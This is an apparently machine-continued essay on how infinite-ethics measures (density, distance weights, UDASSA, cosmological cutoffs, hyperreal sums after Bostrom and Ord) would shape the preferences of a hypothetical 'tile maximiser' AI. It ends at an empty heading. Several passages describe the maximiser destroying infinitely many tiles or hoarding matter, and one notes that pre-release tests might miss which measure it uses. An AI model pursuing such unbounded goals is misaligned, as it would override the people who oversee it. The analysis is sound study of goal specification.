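A ceiling on utility keeps expected values finite by making each further tile count for less. A measure does it by making some tiles count for less than others. Instead of asking how many tiles there are, the agent asks how much weight they have, and the designers choose the weights so that even infinitely many tiles can have a finite total. The goal becomes

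U = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

where w₁ is the weight of the first tile, w₂ the weight of the second, and so on. In a plain count, every weight is 1.

No choice of weights can treat infinitely many tiles equally and also give a finite total above zero. If every tile gets the same positive weight, however small, the total is infinite, and if every tile gets zero weight, the total is zero. The designers can therefore either give more weight to some tiles, such as those that are nearby, easy to describe or made early, or treat all tiles alike and stop calculating the total by adding up individual weights, as they do when they measure density.

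### Tiles per unit of volume

The density of tiles is the number inside a ball divided by the ball's volume, in the limit of ever larger balls:

density = limit of (tiles within distance r)/(volume within distance r) as r grows

Density is the spatial counterpart of average reward. Bostrom considers a version for moral value that uses balls in spacetime and requires the limit to be the same from every starting point. Unlike the rankings of endless streams, density gives each world an ordinary number that an agent can multiply by a probability. For example, an even chance of four tiles per cubic light year or none has an expected density of two.

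Gunter's *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* (2019) uses the same definition for the density of observers and explains why the starting point usually doesn't matter. As two balls with different centres grow, they come to overlap almost completely. If there is a limit to how tightly observers can be packed, the parts that don't overlap make no difference to the final density.

The shape of the region can matter, though. Suppose tiles cover four wedges of a flat plane, each 10 degrees wide, extending north, east, south and west from one point. Growing circles around that point give a density of 40/360, or about 11.1%. Growing squares give 8.7% if their sides face the wedges and 16.1% if their corners do. The philosophers Arntzenius and Dorr used a similar example to question whether a global density exists. Gunter replies that a square, unlike a circle, needs an orientation, so we should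 use circles unless the laws of physics single out some directions.

Circles don't always give an answer either. Gunter describes a world of alternating empty and full rings, each with the same area as everything inside it. The density rises towards 2/3 with each full ring and falls back towards 1/3 with each empty one, so it never settles on one value. He thinks our universe is very unlikely to have a large-scale pattern like this.

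His argument about overlapping balls also assumes that space is flat or nearly so. In open space, the volume of a ball eventually grows exponentially with its radius, so the outer layer never becomes negligible. The estimate of Ω_K that includes the DESI galaxy data is 0.0021. If that were the true value, the radius of curvature would be about 314 billion light years, and an outer layer of that thickness would contain about 86% of the volume of a large enough ball. Density would still be well defined if tiles were spread evenly, but in an uneven universe it could depend on where the ball is centred.

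An agent that compares different possible universes must also decide what counts as the same volume in each. Gunter imagines two universes that are identical except that every physical structure in one is half the size. In three dimensions, the smaller structures would have eight times the density, although nothing important seems to differ. He suggests measuring a region by the greatest amount of information it can hold. A universe made of a one-dimensional tape of cells could then be compared cell by cell with one made of a two-dimensional grid. The method doesn't work as it stands if space is continuous, because the exact position of a single particle could take infinitely many bits to record.

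For a tile maximiser, the more basic problem is that density, like average reward, is unaffected by any finite change. Suppose the agent adds 10^50 tiles. This raises the average within 10 billion light years by about 2 × 10^19 tiles per cubic light year, but the average within 10^40 light years by only about 2 × 10^−71. The increase approaches zero as the radius grows, so the agent's options tie, as they did under the plain count.

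### Choosing for every copy at once

Bostrom thinks the density approach is useless without another change, which he calls class action. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many exact copies of the agent, all facing the same decision. If the agent evaluates its choice as though it were choosing for every copy, the choice has infinitely many effects spread through space, and these can change the density.

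Suppose there is on average one copy of the agent per 10^100 cubic light years, and each can make 10^50 tiles. If they all do so, they add 10^−50 tiles per cubic light year. That density is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the ball grows. Twice as many tiles per copy would add twice the density, so the agent again prefers plans that make more tiles, and it builds its factories and probes.

The agent has no causal influence on its copies, so crediting it with what they do needs a justification. Bostrom notes that evidential decision theory supplies one, since it tells an agent to choose the option that would be the best news, and learning what one copy does tells us what the others do. Causal decision theorists reject this argument because they count only what an act brings about, but Bostrom suggests that they could still adopt class action as a separate moral principle. The designers of a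 machine can similarly write it into the selection rule. The idea also seems to fit software unusually well, because copies of a deterministic program produce the same output when given the same inputs.

Class action has a side effect when the agent is unsure which kind of universe it is in. Suppose it is 99% sure of a cosmology with one copy per 10^100 cubic light years, and gives the remaining 1% to a cosmology with one copy per 10^90. Plan X adds 10^20 tiles per copy if the first cosmology is true and nothing otherwise. Plan Y adds the same number if the second is true and nothing otherwise. The expected gains in density are:

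- Plan X: 0.99 × 10^20/10^100 = 9.9 × 10^−81
- Plan Y: 0.01 × 10^20/10^90 = 10^−72

The agent prefers Y by a factor of about a hundred million, although Y almost certainly achieves nothing. It plans for the universe in which its copies are most common. Gunter also favours a rule for forming beliefs that already gives more credence to universes with a higher density of observers like oneself. An agent that used both this rule and class action would count the frequency of its copies twice, once in its probabilities and again in its utilities.

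The main objection to density, as to other rules that depend on position, is that rearranging tiles can change it. If every tile in an infinite universe moved so that the gaps between neighbours shrank by a tenth, the density would rise without anyone making a tile. However, tiles far from the centre would have to travel enormous distances. If no tile moves further than some fixed distance, then in flat space only tiles near the surface of a large ball can enter or leave it, and their effect on the density inside vanishes as the ball grows. Copies of an agent with finite reach therefore can't raise the density by moving tiles around, even if they all act together.

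Open space is again an exception. If its radius of curvature is 314 billion light years, moving every tile one billion light years towards a common centre would raise the density measured from that centre by about 0.6%. The copies would first have to agree on a centre, and most of them could never communicate.

Density also doesn't account for the size of a universe. A universe of one cubic metre with ten tiles would score higher than an infinite universe with nine tiles in every cubic metre. Bostrom points out that anyone who cares about totals would have to add a rule that ranks every infinite universe of positive density above every finite one.

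### Weights that fall with distance

Another way to get a finite total is to give a tile less weight the further it is from some fixed point, such as the place where the designers first switched the agent on. A simple formula is

w = e^(−d/L)

where d is the tile's distance from that point and L is a length that the designers choose. Whenever the distance grows by L, the weight falls to about 37% of what it was.

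The weights must fall fairly fast because the volume of a thin shell grows with the square of its radius. If tiles are spread evenly through space, weights that fall as 1/d³ still give an infinite total. Weights of 1/d⁴ fall fast enough, and so do those from the exponential formula. With that formula, ρ tiles per unit of volume throughout infinite flat space have a total weight of 8πρL³. Because this total is finite, one more tile at distance d always increases it by e^(−d/L), so the agent has a reason to make the tile without relying on class action.

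The drawback is that the agent strongly prefers tiles near its starting point. If L is one billion light years, a tile at the edge of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years away, weighs about a fifteen-millionth as much as one beside the starting point. The agent would still send out probes, but it would have them bring material back. Clay found one billion light years away is worth about 2.7 times as much at the starting point, so bringing it back is worthwhile if less than about 63% of it is lost or used as fuel on the way. We should expect such an agent to pack the space around its starting point as tightly as physics allows.

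It also matters that the point is fixed. If the designers measured distance from the agent's current location, the agent could raise its score by travelling to a place that already had many tiles. An agent that moved away from its factory would also stop valuing the factory's output.

Bostrom gives two reasons for rejecting this approach in ethics. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought nobody would defend caring less about the effects of our acts at "some rate n percent per yard". For the reason given earlier, this objection doesn't apply to the designers of a tile maximiser.

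His other reason is that value might increase with distance faster than the weights fall, which would make the total infinite, just as output can grow faster than a discount on time reduces it. Only a discount rate that became infinite at some distance would rule this out, and everything beyond that distance would then count for nothing. But this problem arises because his examples set no limit on the value a single place can hold. A region can hold only a limited number of tiles at one time, so in flat space the exponential formula gives a finite total however the tiles are arranged. In open space, L must also be less than half the radius of curvature, because otherwise volume grows at least as fast as the weights fall.

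Discounting by distance alone isn't enough if the goal includes all tiles that ever exist, because a nearby factory could keep replacing its tiles for ever. The designers would then have to discount by time as well, with the effects described earlier.

### Weighing tiles by how easy they are to describe

Distance weights require somebody to choose a centre. UDASSA, which stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption", replaces distance with the length of a computer program. *Summary of UDASSA* presents it as a model of conscious beings in a multiverse and credits ideas from Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark, among others. The universal distribution gives each string of bits a measure, namely the probability that a chosen universal computer outputs that string when it runs a random program:

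m(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that outputs x

The self-selection assumption then tells us to treat our present experience as a random draw from all possible experiences, with this measure as the probability. Its original purpose was to work out what we should expect to observe, but we can use the same measure for tiles. A program now has to do two things, which are to generate a universe and to locate one tile in it. Ignoring all but the shortest program, the tile's weight is

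w = 2^−(bits for the universe + bits for the location)

Each program picks out at most one tile, and if no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. The total weight of the tiles therefore can't exceed 1 either, even if infinitely many universes each contain infinitely many tiles. This also solves the problem of programs that create n² tiles, which gave the plain count an infinite expectation under a simplicity prior over universes. The weight of such a universe is split among its tiles, so their combined weight can't exceed it, however many there are.

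An endless row of numbered shelves illustrates how the sharing works. The program has to state a shelf number and mark where the number ends. One standard code does this as follows.

| Shelves | Bits for each shelf | Weight of a tile on each shelf | Weight if all these shelves are full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

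A full row weighs exactly 1. Shelf 1 weighs as much as all the others together, so an agent with this goal would destroy the infinitely many tiles from shelf 3 onwards to put a single tile on shelf 1. It would also move a tile from shelf 1,000 to shelf 1, because this makes the tile count 262,144 times as much. Moving one tile doesn't change the density, but it changes this measure, even if only one tile exists.

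An agent in our universe could therefore gain by placing tiles where they are easy to specify. A program using plain coordinates would need about 283 bits to pick out any cubic centimetre of the affectable universe. But suppose a program could describe the most massive black hole in the region in 200 bits and give a position near it in another 60. That would save 23 bits, so a tile there would get about eight million times the weight of a tile located by coordinates. The agent might also build its own landmark, for example by making one spot hotter than anywhere else, and stack its tiles around it.

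These figures are invented, and the advantage might be much smaller. "The most massive black hole" is a short phrase in English, but a program would have to define mass and black holes in terms of the underlying physics. Some supporters of UDASSA accept that it favours places near landmarks, but doubt that most landmarks save many bits.

The size of a tile may also matter. A standard puzzle about UDASSA concerns a conscious program that runs on a computer two atoms thick. If a locator is a set of coordinates, twice as many locators point to this computer as to one that is one atom thick, so the program's experiences have twice the weight. By the same reasoning, a tile twice as thick would be given as much weight as two thin ones, and an agent that could make either from the same clay would have no reason to prefer the two thin tiles.

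This changes if the shortest programs find tiles by searching. Such a program might describe what a tile looks like, list everything that matches, and pick an entry from the list. Thickness then no longer matters, but the number of tiles does. With the code in the table, a list of N tiles has a total weight of N/(N + 1) whenever N is one less than a power of two. This is the bounded utility function discussed earlier, with k = 1. If the list is already infinite, its total weight is 1. Adding a tile pushes others down the list but doesn't change the total, so the agent's options tie again.

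The universal distribution includes both kinds of program. Programs that use coordinates would break the tie, since a new tile fills a location that was empty before, but it isn't clear how much they contribute to the measure. Nobody knows what the shortest programs that locate a tile look like, and no method can calculate the measure exactly. Critics of UDASSA make the same complaint about its original use. They suspect that people read their own preferences into programs that nobody has written.

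The choice of universal computer adds further uncertainty. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing computers lengthens the shortest description of a tile by at most the length of that program. The agent compares weights, and each extra bit halves a weight, so this difference matters even though it is often negligible for descriptions millions of bits long. If two computers can imitate each other with 100 extra bits, the weights they give a tile can differ by a factor of up to about 10^30. The designers could choose the simplest computer they can think of, but which computer is simplest depends on how they measure simplicity.

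### Cutoffs in an endlessly inflating universe

Cosmologists need a measure for a different reason. In many models of inflation, the rapid expansion stops in some places but creates new inflating space elsewhere faster than it stops. New "pocket universes", each as large as ours or larger, therefore keep forming forever. Everything that can happen then happens infinitely often, so cosmologists can't use a theory to work out which of two observations is more likely until they choose a way to compare the infinities. The usual approach is to cut the universe off at some time, count each kind of event up to then, and find what the ratios between the counts approach as the cutoff moves later.

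The last few years before the cutoff always matter here, however late the cutoff is, whereas in a steady population they would hardly matter if the cutoff were late. Suppose that the number of new pockets doubles at every step, and compare two plans that every copy of the agent could follow. Under the quick plan, each pocket gets one tile a step after it forms. Under the slow plan, it gets three tiles three steps after it forms. By step T, the quick plan has produced about 2^T tiles and the slow plan about 3 × 2^(T−2), which is three quarters as many. The quick plan stays ahead for ever, although every pocket ends up with three times as many tiles under the slow plan.

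How strong this effect is depends on how we define the time at which to cut. Three definitions show the range.

**Proper time** is the time that a clock would show if it moved along with the matter around it. Suppose the inflating volume grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 10^−37 seconds, a typical figure for inflation at very high energies. In one second it grows by a factor of

e^(10^37)

which is a 1 followed by about 4 × 10^36 zeros. Whatever the cutoff, pockets that are one second younger outnumber the older ones by this factor. We should therefore expect to live at almost the earliest moment at which observers can exist at all. Any civilisation that could have arisen a second sooner after its big bang would be overwhelmingly more common than ours. Our universe is about 13.8 billion years old and shows no sign of such haste. Cosmologists call this the youngness paradox, and it is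 the main reason why most of them have given up the simple proper-time cutoff.

A tile maximiser with this measure would be extremely impatient. Even a nanosecond's delay divides a tile's weight by e^(10^28), so the agent would prefer one tile now to any number that could fit into the affectable universe a second later. If it could make one bad tile right away, it would do that rather than start building a factory.

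**Scale-factor time** measures how much space has expanded instead of how long the expansion took. By this measure, a second of inflation is enormously longer than a second in our present universe. A tile's weight falls roughly as the cube of how much space expands between the birth of its pocket and the making of the tile. Under the standard cosmological model, distances will double about 11 billion years from now, so a tile made then would weigh an eighth as much as one made today. The weight would halve in about 3.5 billion years, so the agent would wait up to that long to double its output.

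This is much closer to sensible planning, but it leaves open where to measure the expansion. Space between distant galaxies expands, while a galaxy doesn't, because gravity holds it together. The agent would lose nothing by waiting if it measured expansion inside its own galaxy, but it would lose the amounts just given if it used the average over a large region.

**The causal patch** follows a single path through space and time and includes only events that could send a signal to some point on that path, so it doesn't need a universal time. Cosmologists then average over the histories the path might have. The total is finite only if the path ends, as it does in models where the surrounding space eventually decays into a region that collapses.

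If the designers chose a path that stayed on Earth, the agent would care about a finite region, and one extra tile there would increase the total. But this region would be smaller than the one the agent can reach. Light can travel out and back only if the destination is within half the radius of the affectable universe, or about 8.2 billion light years. Tiles made further away would not count, because no signal from them could ever reach Earth. The agent would build in about an eighth of the affectable volume and use the rest as a source of materials to carry inwards.

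Critics of these cutoffs object that cosmologists choose between them by which ones avoid absurd results, when a real theory ought to determine the answer. Supporters can reply that a cutoff makes predictions, for instance about the age of the universe that a typical observer should see, so observations could rule out at least some of them. The causal patch is also independently motivated by the study of black holes, where physicists avoid certain contradictions by describing only what a single observer could see. However, the patch's averages depend on where the path starts, and nobody knows how the universe began.

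### Whether a measure is found or chosen

The youngness paradox shows that evidence can count against a measure when we use it to make predictions. Our universe is too old for the proper-time cutoff to describe what observers should expect. It doesn't follow that evidence can also determine how much an agent should value each tile. Designers could still build a machine that cared about tiles in proportion to their proper-time weights. That goal would be strange, but it isn't a prediction, so the age of the universe wouldn't make it false.

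People who have worked on UDASSA interpret its weights either as how much each experience exists or as how much we care about it. On the first interpretation, the measure would apply even to an agent whose designers never mentioned one. If one tile existed twice as much as another, an agent told to maximise the amount of tile in existence would presumably have to count it twice. It is hard to see what evidence could show this, because a tile that existed more would look, weigh and break like any other.

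The second reading leaves the weights to the designers, which seems the better account of a goal, but the agent still needs a measure for its beliefs. Suppose a gauge shows that the kiln is hot. In an infinite universe, infinitely many copies of the agent see this reading when the kiln is hot, and infinitely many see it when the gauge is broken. To decide whether to load the clay, the agent needs the probability that its own gauge is working, and a plain count of copies gives infinity divided by infinity. Even an agent that counts only the tiles it adds has this problem. Gunter writes the weight of each observer's experience as a separate term in his equations. He considers the choice of this term the most important part of a theory of such reasoning and the only part that doesn't follow from the laws of probability.

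In 2026 participants in an online discussion debated a proposal to do without a measure. It would use numbers for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, such as the hyperreals, to add up every occurrence of each possible next observation across all possible worlds. Dividing each sum by the total would give probabilities. The same method would let an agent add up everything it cares about, so a tile maximiser could go back to counting tiles.

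One objection, which the critic thought fatal, was that the results of infinite sums depend on the order of the terms. Another was that counting can't replace probability even in simple cases, such as a biased coin, whose two outcomes aren't equally likely. The proposer answered that the sum was meant to run over whole computations, and that within a quantum universe one would still integrate using the weights that physics supplies. The proposer thus conceded that a measure is needed inside each universe.

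The proposer also hoped that a preference for simple worlds might emerge from the counting, because simple worlds might occur more often. Other participants pointed out that something like this already happens with the universal distribution. If all strings of some large length M get equal weight, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the share of a 20-bit program, because it begins 2^(M−10) of the strings and the longer program begins only 2^(M−20). The proposer at first replied that this method introduces length by grouping programs by length. Someone else suggested drawing one endless program at random, bit by bit, which gives the same weights without the grouping. The proposer accepted that the universal distribution was more natural than the original post had allowed.

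The example suggests that counting equally still involves choosing a measure. Drawing each bit with a fair coin is a measure on endless programs, and a biased coin would give different weights. Likewise, if a sum depends on the order of its terms, somebody has to choose the order, and that choice then functions like a measure.

Designers who don't think about which measure to use will probably choose one by accident. If the agent's software adds up tiles outwards from its own position until it runs out of computing time, it has a cutoff at some distance. If it estimates the total by sampling random places, each tile counts in proportion to its chance of being sampled. The table shows what the agent would prefer under different measures. Each column compares one tile at home today with two tiles somewhere else or later. The distance weights use an L of one billion light years and no discount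 for time. The density and the first two cutoffs assume class action.

| Measure | Two at home in one second | Two at home in 5 billion years | Two in a galaxy 10 billion light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Two | Two | Two |
| Distance weights | Two | Two | One |
| Description length | Depends on the computer | Depends on the computer | Depends on the computer |
| Proper-time cutoff | One | One | One |
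| Scale-factor cutoff | Two | One | One |
| Causal patch around Earth | Two | Two | One |

A more reflective agent might notice that its instructions were ambiguous and try to give some credence to each measure. It would then need to decide how to scale the measures relative to each other. Multiplying all the distance weights by a thousand makes no difference to an agent that uses only those weights, but in a mixture it would give them a thousand times the influence. The instruction to make as many tiles as possible doesn't specify which scale to use.

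Testing the agent before release might not reveal which measure it uses. In a warehouse, where distances are a few metres and delays a few hours, density with class action, distance weights, the scale-factor cutoff and the causal patch all agree almost exactly with the plain count. They differ substantially only when the agent starts to plan across billions of years or light years.

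## Hyperreal totals, from Bostrom's sketch to Ord's 2025 theory

Designers can also count every tile equally, rather than giving tiles different weights, and let the total be a hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the ordinary (or "real") numbers to include infinite ones, and adding one to an infinite number always makes it larger. The mathematician Abraham Robinson developed them in the 1960s as an alternative foundation for calculus.

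### Numbers built from sequences

A hyperreal number is an endless sequence of ordinary numbers treated as a single number. The number 5 becomes 5, 5, 5, …, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number, written ω (omega). Arithmetic works one place at a time, so ω + 1 is 2, 3, 4, … and 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …. Dividing 1 by ω gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which is an infinitesimal, a number above zero but below every positive ordinary number.

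One hyperreal number is larger than another if its sequence is larger at "almost all" places. Being larger at all but finitely many places is enough. For example, ω is larger than 5 because its sequence is larger from the sixth place on. Two sequences that differ at only finitely many places represent the same number.

But 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are each ahead at infinitely many places. As in the complete rankings described earlier, an ultrafilter settles such cases by classifying every set of places as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and finite sets are small. If the set of odd places is large, the first sequence equals 1 and the second equals 0. Otherwise, the values are swapped. Many ultrafilters meet these conditions, but nobody can write one down, because constructing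 one requires the axiom of choice.

The hyperreals obey the familiar rules of arithmetic whichever ultrafilter we use. By the transfer principle, every first-order statement that is true of the ordinary numbers is also true of the hyperreals. A first-order statement is, roughly, one about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. For example, adding 1 to a number makes it larger, even if the number is infinite.

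### Why the total has to be a running total

The hyperreals alone don't determine which number a world gets. In 2011, Bostrom considered two ways to assign one. The simpler method makes the contents of each location one term of the sequence, so an endless row of shelves with one tile each becomes 1, 1, 1, …. This correctly ranks 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, …. However, 1, 3, 1, 1, … differs from 1, 1, 1, … at only one place, so both sequences represent the same hyperreal number, and the two extra tiles make no difference. An agent that can change only finitely many shelves therefore can't change the total, just as it couldn't under the plain count.

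The other method, for which Bostrom credits the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the running totals as the sequence.

| Tiles on each shelf | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 1, 3, 1, … | 1, 2, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | ω² |

Adding two tiles to any shelf now raises the total by exactly two, because every running total from that shelf onwards is two higher.

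The agent can also multiply these totals by probabilities, which it can't do with a mere ranking. Suppose it can have 1, 3, 1, 1, … for certain, or take a gamble that gives 1, 1, 1, … with probability p and 1, 4, 1, 1, … otherwise. The certain option is worth ω + 2. The gamble is worth

p × ω + (1 − p) × (ω + 3) = ω + 3 − 3p

so it is better if p is below one third.

For tiles spread through space, Bostrom draws a ball around the agent, then balls of two, three and four times the volume, and so on. The number of tiles in each ball gives the sequence. This doesn't settle the total for a world with a second infinite region that no ball around the agent ever reaches, because nothing marks out a centre there. In one of his examples, such a region has a total of −2ω + 1 from one starting point and 2ω − 1 from another two places away.

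### Ord's theory of endless sums

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, extends the idea to all endless sums and integrals. Ordinarily, the value of an endless sum is the limit of its running totals. If they grow without bound, the answer is ∞, and if they swing back and forth, there may be no answer. Ord instead takes the sequence of running totals as the answer, which amounts to adding up the first ω terms. He does the same for integrals, which add up a continuously varying quantity such as the output of a factory that never pauses. When the ordinary answer is finite, his is the same or differs by an infinitesimal. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … comes to 1 − 1/2^ω.

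Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, had already given hyperreal totals to endless streams of utility, including streams that grow exponentially. Ord acknowledges this work and adds a treatment of integrals, expected values and space.

The theory distinguishes between infinities that have the same cardinal count. A factory that makes a tile only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on produces √ω tiles, rounded down. Ord calls this a lesser infinity, meaning an infinite number smaller than any positive ordinary fraction of ω. He applies the idea to the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 suggestion that a finite store of energy could support life for ever if periods of activity alternated with ever longer hibernation. Ord puts the value of such a future at around log ω. A tile factory on this schedule would produce about log ω tiles,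 far fewer than one that made a tile every day.

Averages also become more precise. The earlier agent that idles for a million years now averages 1 − (32 trillion)/ω, so it ranks just below one that starts at once.

Ord acknowledges that anyone who only wants a ranking can use the overtaking criterion, since one stream has a larger total under every ultrafilter exactly when it overtakes the other. He has some sympathy with the complaint that his theory is "asymptotics in disguise", just another way of describing how running totals grow. He replies that the same is true of π, which we could replace with statements about polygons with more and more sides, though mathematics would be much harder without a number for it.

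Giving every option a hyperreal total doesn't guarantee that there is a best option. The machine-building agent described earlier produces k(ω − k) tiles if it builds for k days. Ten days give 10ω − 100 tiles and eleven give 11ω − 121, which is larger, so the agent should always build for longer. Ord does not claim to solve problems of this kind.

### Expected numbers of tiles

The tie that started the whole problem does disappear. Suppose there are ω tiles beyond the agent's reach with probability p, and none otherwise, and that the agent adds N tiles in either case. The expected total is

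p × (ω + N) + (1 − p) × N = pω + N

The first term is the same for every option, so the agent chooses the option with the largest N. A 50% chance of ω tiles is worth ω/2, half as much as ω tiles for certain.

Any positive real probability of ω tiles is still worth more than any finite number of tiles. A 1 in 10^100 chance is worth ω/10^100 tiles, which is infinite. Only an infinitesimal probability, such as 1/ω, would make the prospect's value finite. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical in this sense. He points out that very large finite values cause similar problems. His best guess is that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand of us, but a maximiser has no such limits unless its designers add them.

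The theory also gives a value to the St Petersburg gamble, whose possible prizes of 2, 4, 8, … tiles each add one tile to the expectation. Ord counts up through every number of tiles, adding the contribution of each. The running total at n tiles is log₂ n, rounded down, so a ticket is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinitely smaller than ω, so even a tiny chance of ω tiles is better than a ticket. The result depends on how we set out the sum. If we add one prize at each step instead, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, … and a ticket is worth ω.

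This sensitivity can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the organisers add one tile to every prize, making them 3, 5, 9 and so on. If we stop the sum at 9 tiles, the new ticket's total is 3.875 and the old one's is 3. If we stop at 8, the prize of 9 isn't included, so the new ticket's total is only 2.75, while the old one's is still 3. The same thing happens at every power of two. If the ultrafilter classifies the powers of two as a large set, the agent will slightly prefer the old ticket, even though it pays one tile less however the coin falls.

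Ord recognises the underlying weakness, that shifting or stretching the scale of prizes can change the result in the wrong way. He suggests adding up the outcomes in order from worst to best, giving each a width equal to its probability. The new ticket is then ahead by 1 minus an infinitesimal, as it should be. He presents this as a promising direction but does not work it out in full.

A ticket is also worth more than any prize it can give. An agent that gave up a guaranteed log₂ ω tiles for a ticket would be certain to regret it. Ord notes that no finite value would work either, because a version of the gamble that stops after enough tosses has a higher expected prize than any given finite number. His best guess is that we have to give up the version of the sure-thing principle that rules out valuing a gamble above every prize it can give.

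In the discussion of Ord's forum post about the paper, one reader questioned whether expected values are still justified. The standard argument for them assumes continuity, which here means that no outcome is infinitely better than another, and Ord rejects this. He replied that continuity is obviously false when infinite values are at stake, but he wasn't sure what role it plays in justifying expected values. Another reader thought that without continuity we would get a list of utilities to compare in order of priority. This reader also thought that extending the sure-thing principle to infinitely many outcomes would put a limit on each utility in the list, which would rule out St Petersburg gambles.

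Hyperreals probably don't solve the problem for an agent with a simplicity prior. The running total of the differences between two of its actions can keep changing sign, and then which action is better depends on the choice of ultrafilter.

### Tiles spread through space

Ord extends the method to space by letting a ball or cube grow from a starting point. With an even density of ρ tiles per unit of volume, the ball gives a total of (4/3)πρω³ and the cube gives 8ρω³. Dividing the first total by 4π/3, the volume of a ball of radius 1, and the second by 8, the volume of the corresponding cube, gives ρω³ in both cases. Before this division, adding one tile anywhere raises the total by exactly one.

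The starting point can matter a great deal. In a flat universe with tiles throughout one half and none in the other, moving the starting point a distance d into the full half raises the total by about πρdω², which is infinite. If the designers centred the ball on the agent's current location, the agent would value one step towards the full half above any finite number of new tiles. They could avoid this by fixing the centre, but the laws of physics don't supply one. Ord says the theory needs substantial further development before it could work in a realistic universe.

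Ord also has no principled reason for choosing ω as the unit of infinity, and suggests the choice may be as arbitrary as using a platinum rod to define the metre. The number of tiles also depends on the steps used in the sum. A factory that makes one tile a day produces ω tiles if each step is a day, but only about ω/24 if each step is an hour. This isn't a problem if all the options use the same steps. But an agent comparing a chance of an endless future with a chance of an endless row of shelves needs an exchange rate between steps in time and steps in space, which the designers have to choose.

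Combining time and space causes another difficulty. If each shelf in an endless row holds one tile every day for ever, and we count each tile once a day, the total seems to be ω × ω = ω². But a single shelf that holds 1, 3, 5, … tiles on successive days also has a total of ω², although it never holds more than a finite number. Ord suggests counting within a region that grows through time and space together, but the two totals are still equal, even though the row holds infinitely more tiles than the single shelf every day.

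### When moving tiles changes the total

Moving finitely many tiles never changes a hyperreal total, because the running totals agree again after the last shelf involved. Moving infinitely many tiles can change it, as when the robots described earlier rearrange 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … into 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … and the total rises from about ω/3 to about 2ω/3. Any rule that counts every extra tile must let some infinite rearrangements change the total.

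Inserting an empty shelf also changes the total. With one added at the start, the row 1, 2, 3, … becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, … and its total falls by ω, although every tile is still there. Ord replies that taking one tile from every shelf would produce the same row, and that must count as a loss. Since the resulting rows are identical, the theory can't treat the two cases differently. This is a reasonable defence if the shelves are all we know about. But if the goal is only to count tiles, it is still odd that the total depends on how many empty shelves come first.

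The choice of ultrafilter makes some comparisons arbitrary. Bostrom compares a world with nothing of value in it to

1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …

which has running totals of 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …. The places where the running total is 1 form one set, and likewise for −1 and 0. Every ultrafilter classifies exactly one of these three sets as large, so the total is 1, −1 or 0, and the world is better than the empty one, worse or equally good. Negative numbers aren't essential to the example. Adding two tiles at every place turns it into a comparison between 3, 0, 3, 3, 0, 3, … and 2, 2, 2, …, with the same result.

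The choice can change the total by far more than one tile. For example, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2.

Bostrom suggests that a supporter could see this as a virtue, since our intuitions about such pairs are unclear too. Ord considers leaving these sums undefined or picking one ultrafilter, but prefers to assert only what is true under every ultrafilter. We then can't say whether 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive, but we can say that adding 7 to one of its terms raises the sum by 7. This is also the only version designers could build into a machine, because no program can contain a full description of an ultrafilter.

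Ord also considers averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them favour the odd places and half the even ones, the average value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is 1/4, which several older methods for summing such series also give. Weighting the three sets in Bostrom's example equally would give 0, making his two worlds equally good. But Ord has not found a satisfactory way to define the average.

### Tiles without an order

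All these totals depend on adding up value in some order, or at least over a ball that expands through space. Ord couldn't see how to apply the method to an infinite set of people without positions, so he limited it to value spread through space. The instruction "make as many tiles as possible" also refers only to a set. If the tiles are identical and have no positions, the only measure of the set's size is its cardinal number, and the agent's options tie again.

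The designers would have to supply something more, but a set of sites that stays the same under every option is enough, and the sites need no order. Instead of running totals, the designers could use the totals over all finite sets of sites, with an ultrafilter that specifies which collections of these finite sets are large. If, for every site, the finite sets that include it form a large collection, then adding one tile raises the total by exactly one.

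Pivato (2011) proved in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products* that adding up utilities can represent any preferences that treat all positions alike and, when comparing two options, ignore the positions where they are the same. The utilities must be allowed to come from a suitable extended number system. Pivato adds them with a "hypersum", which does not depend on a measure over the positions.

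Without an order, however, fewer comparisons have a definite answer. We can no longer say that filling every second site gives half as many tiles as filling them all. Depending on the ultrafilter, the share could be anything from almost none to almost all. The only comparisons that hold under every ultrafilter are those that Vallentyne and Kagan's first strengthening already makes. These are still enough for an agent whose options differ at finitely many sites.

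Ben West, another participant in the forum discussion, argued that all "reasonable" ways of combining the value of different people amount to adding up hyperreal utilities. His conditions include that the order of combination makes no difference, that any two populations can be compared, and that every population has an opposite that exactly cancels it. The plain count fails the last condition, because cancelling the infinity on both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would leave 1 = 0. His argument therefore assumes that cardinal arithmetic is the wrong way to add up value. West only sketched a proof, and expected people to dispute the conditions more than the mathematics. His argument also shows only that some hyperreal utility function exists, which doesn't help designers choose an ultrafilter or a centre.

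### The reception in 2026

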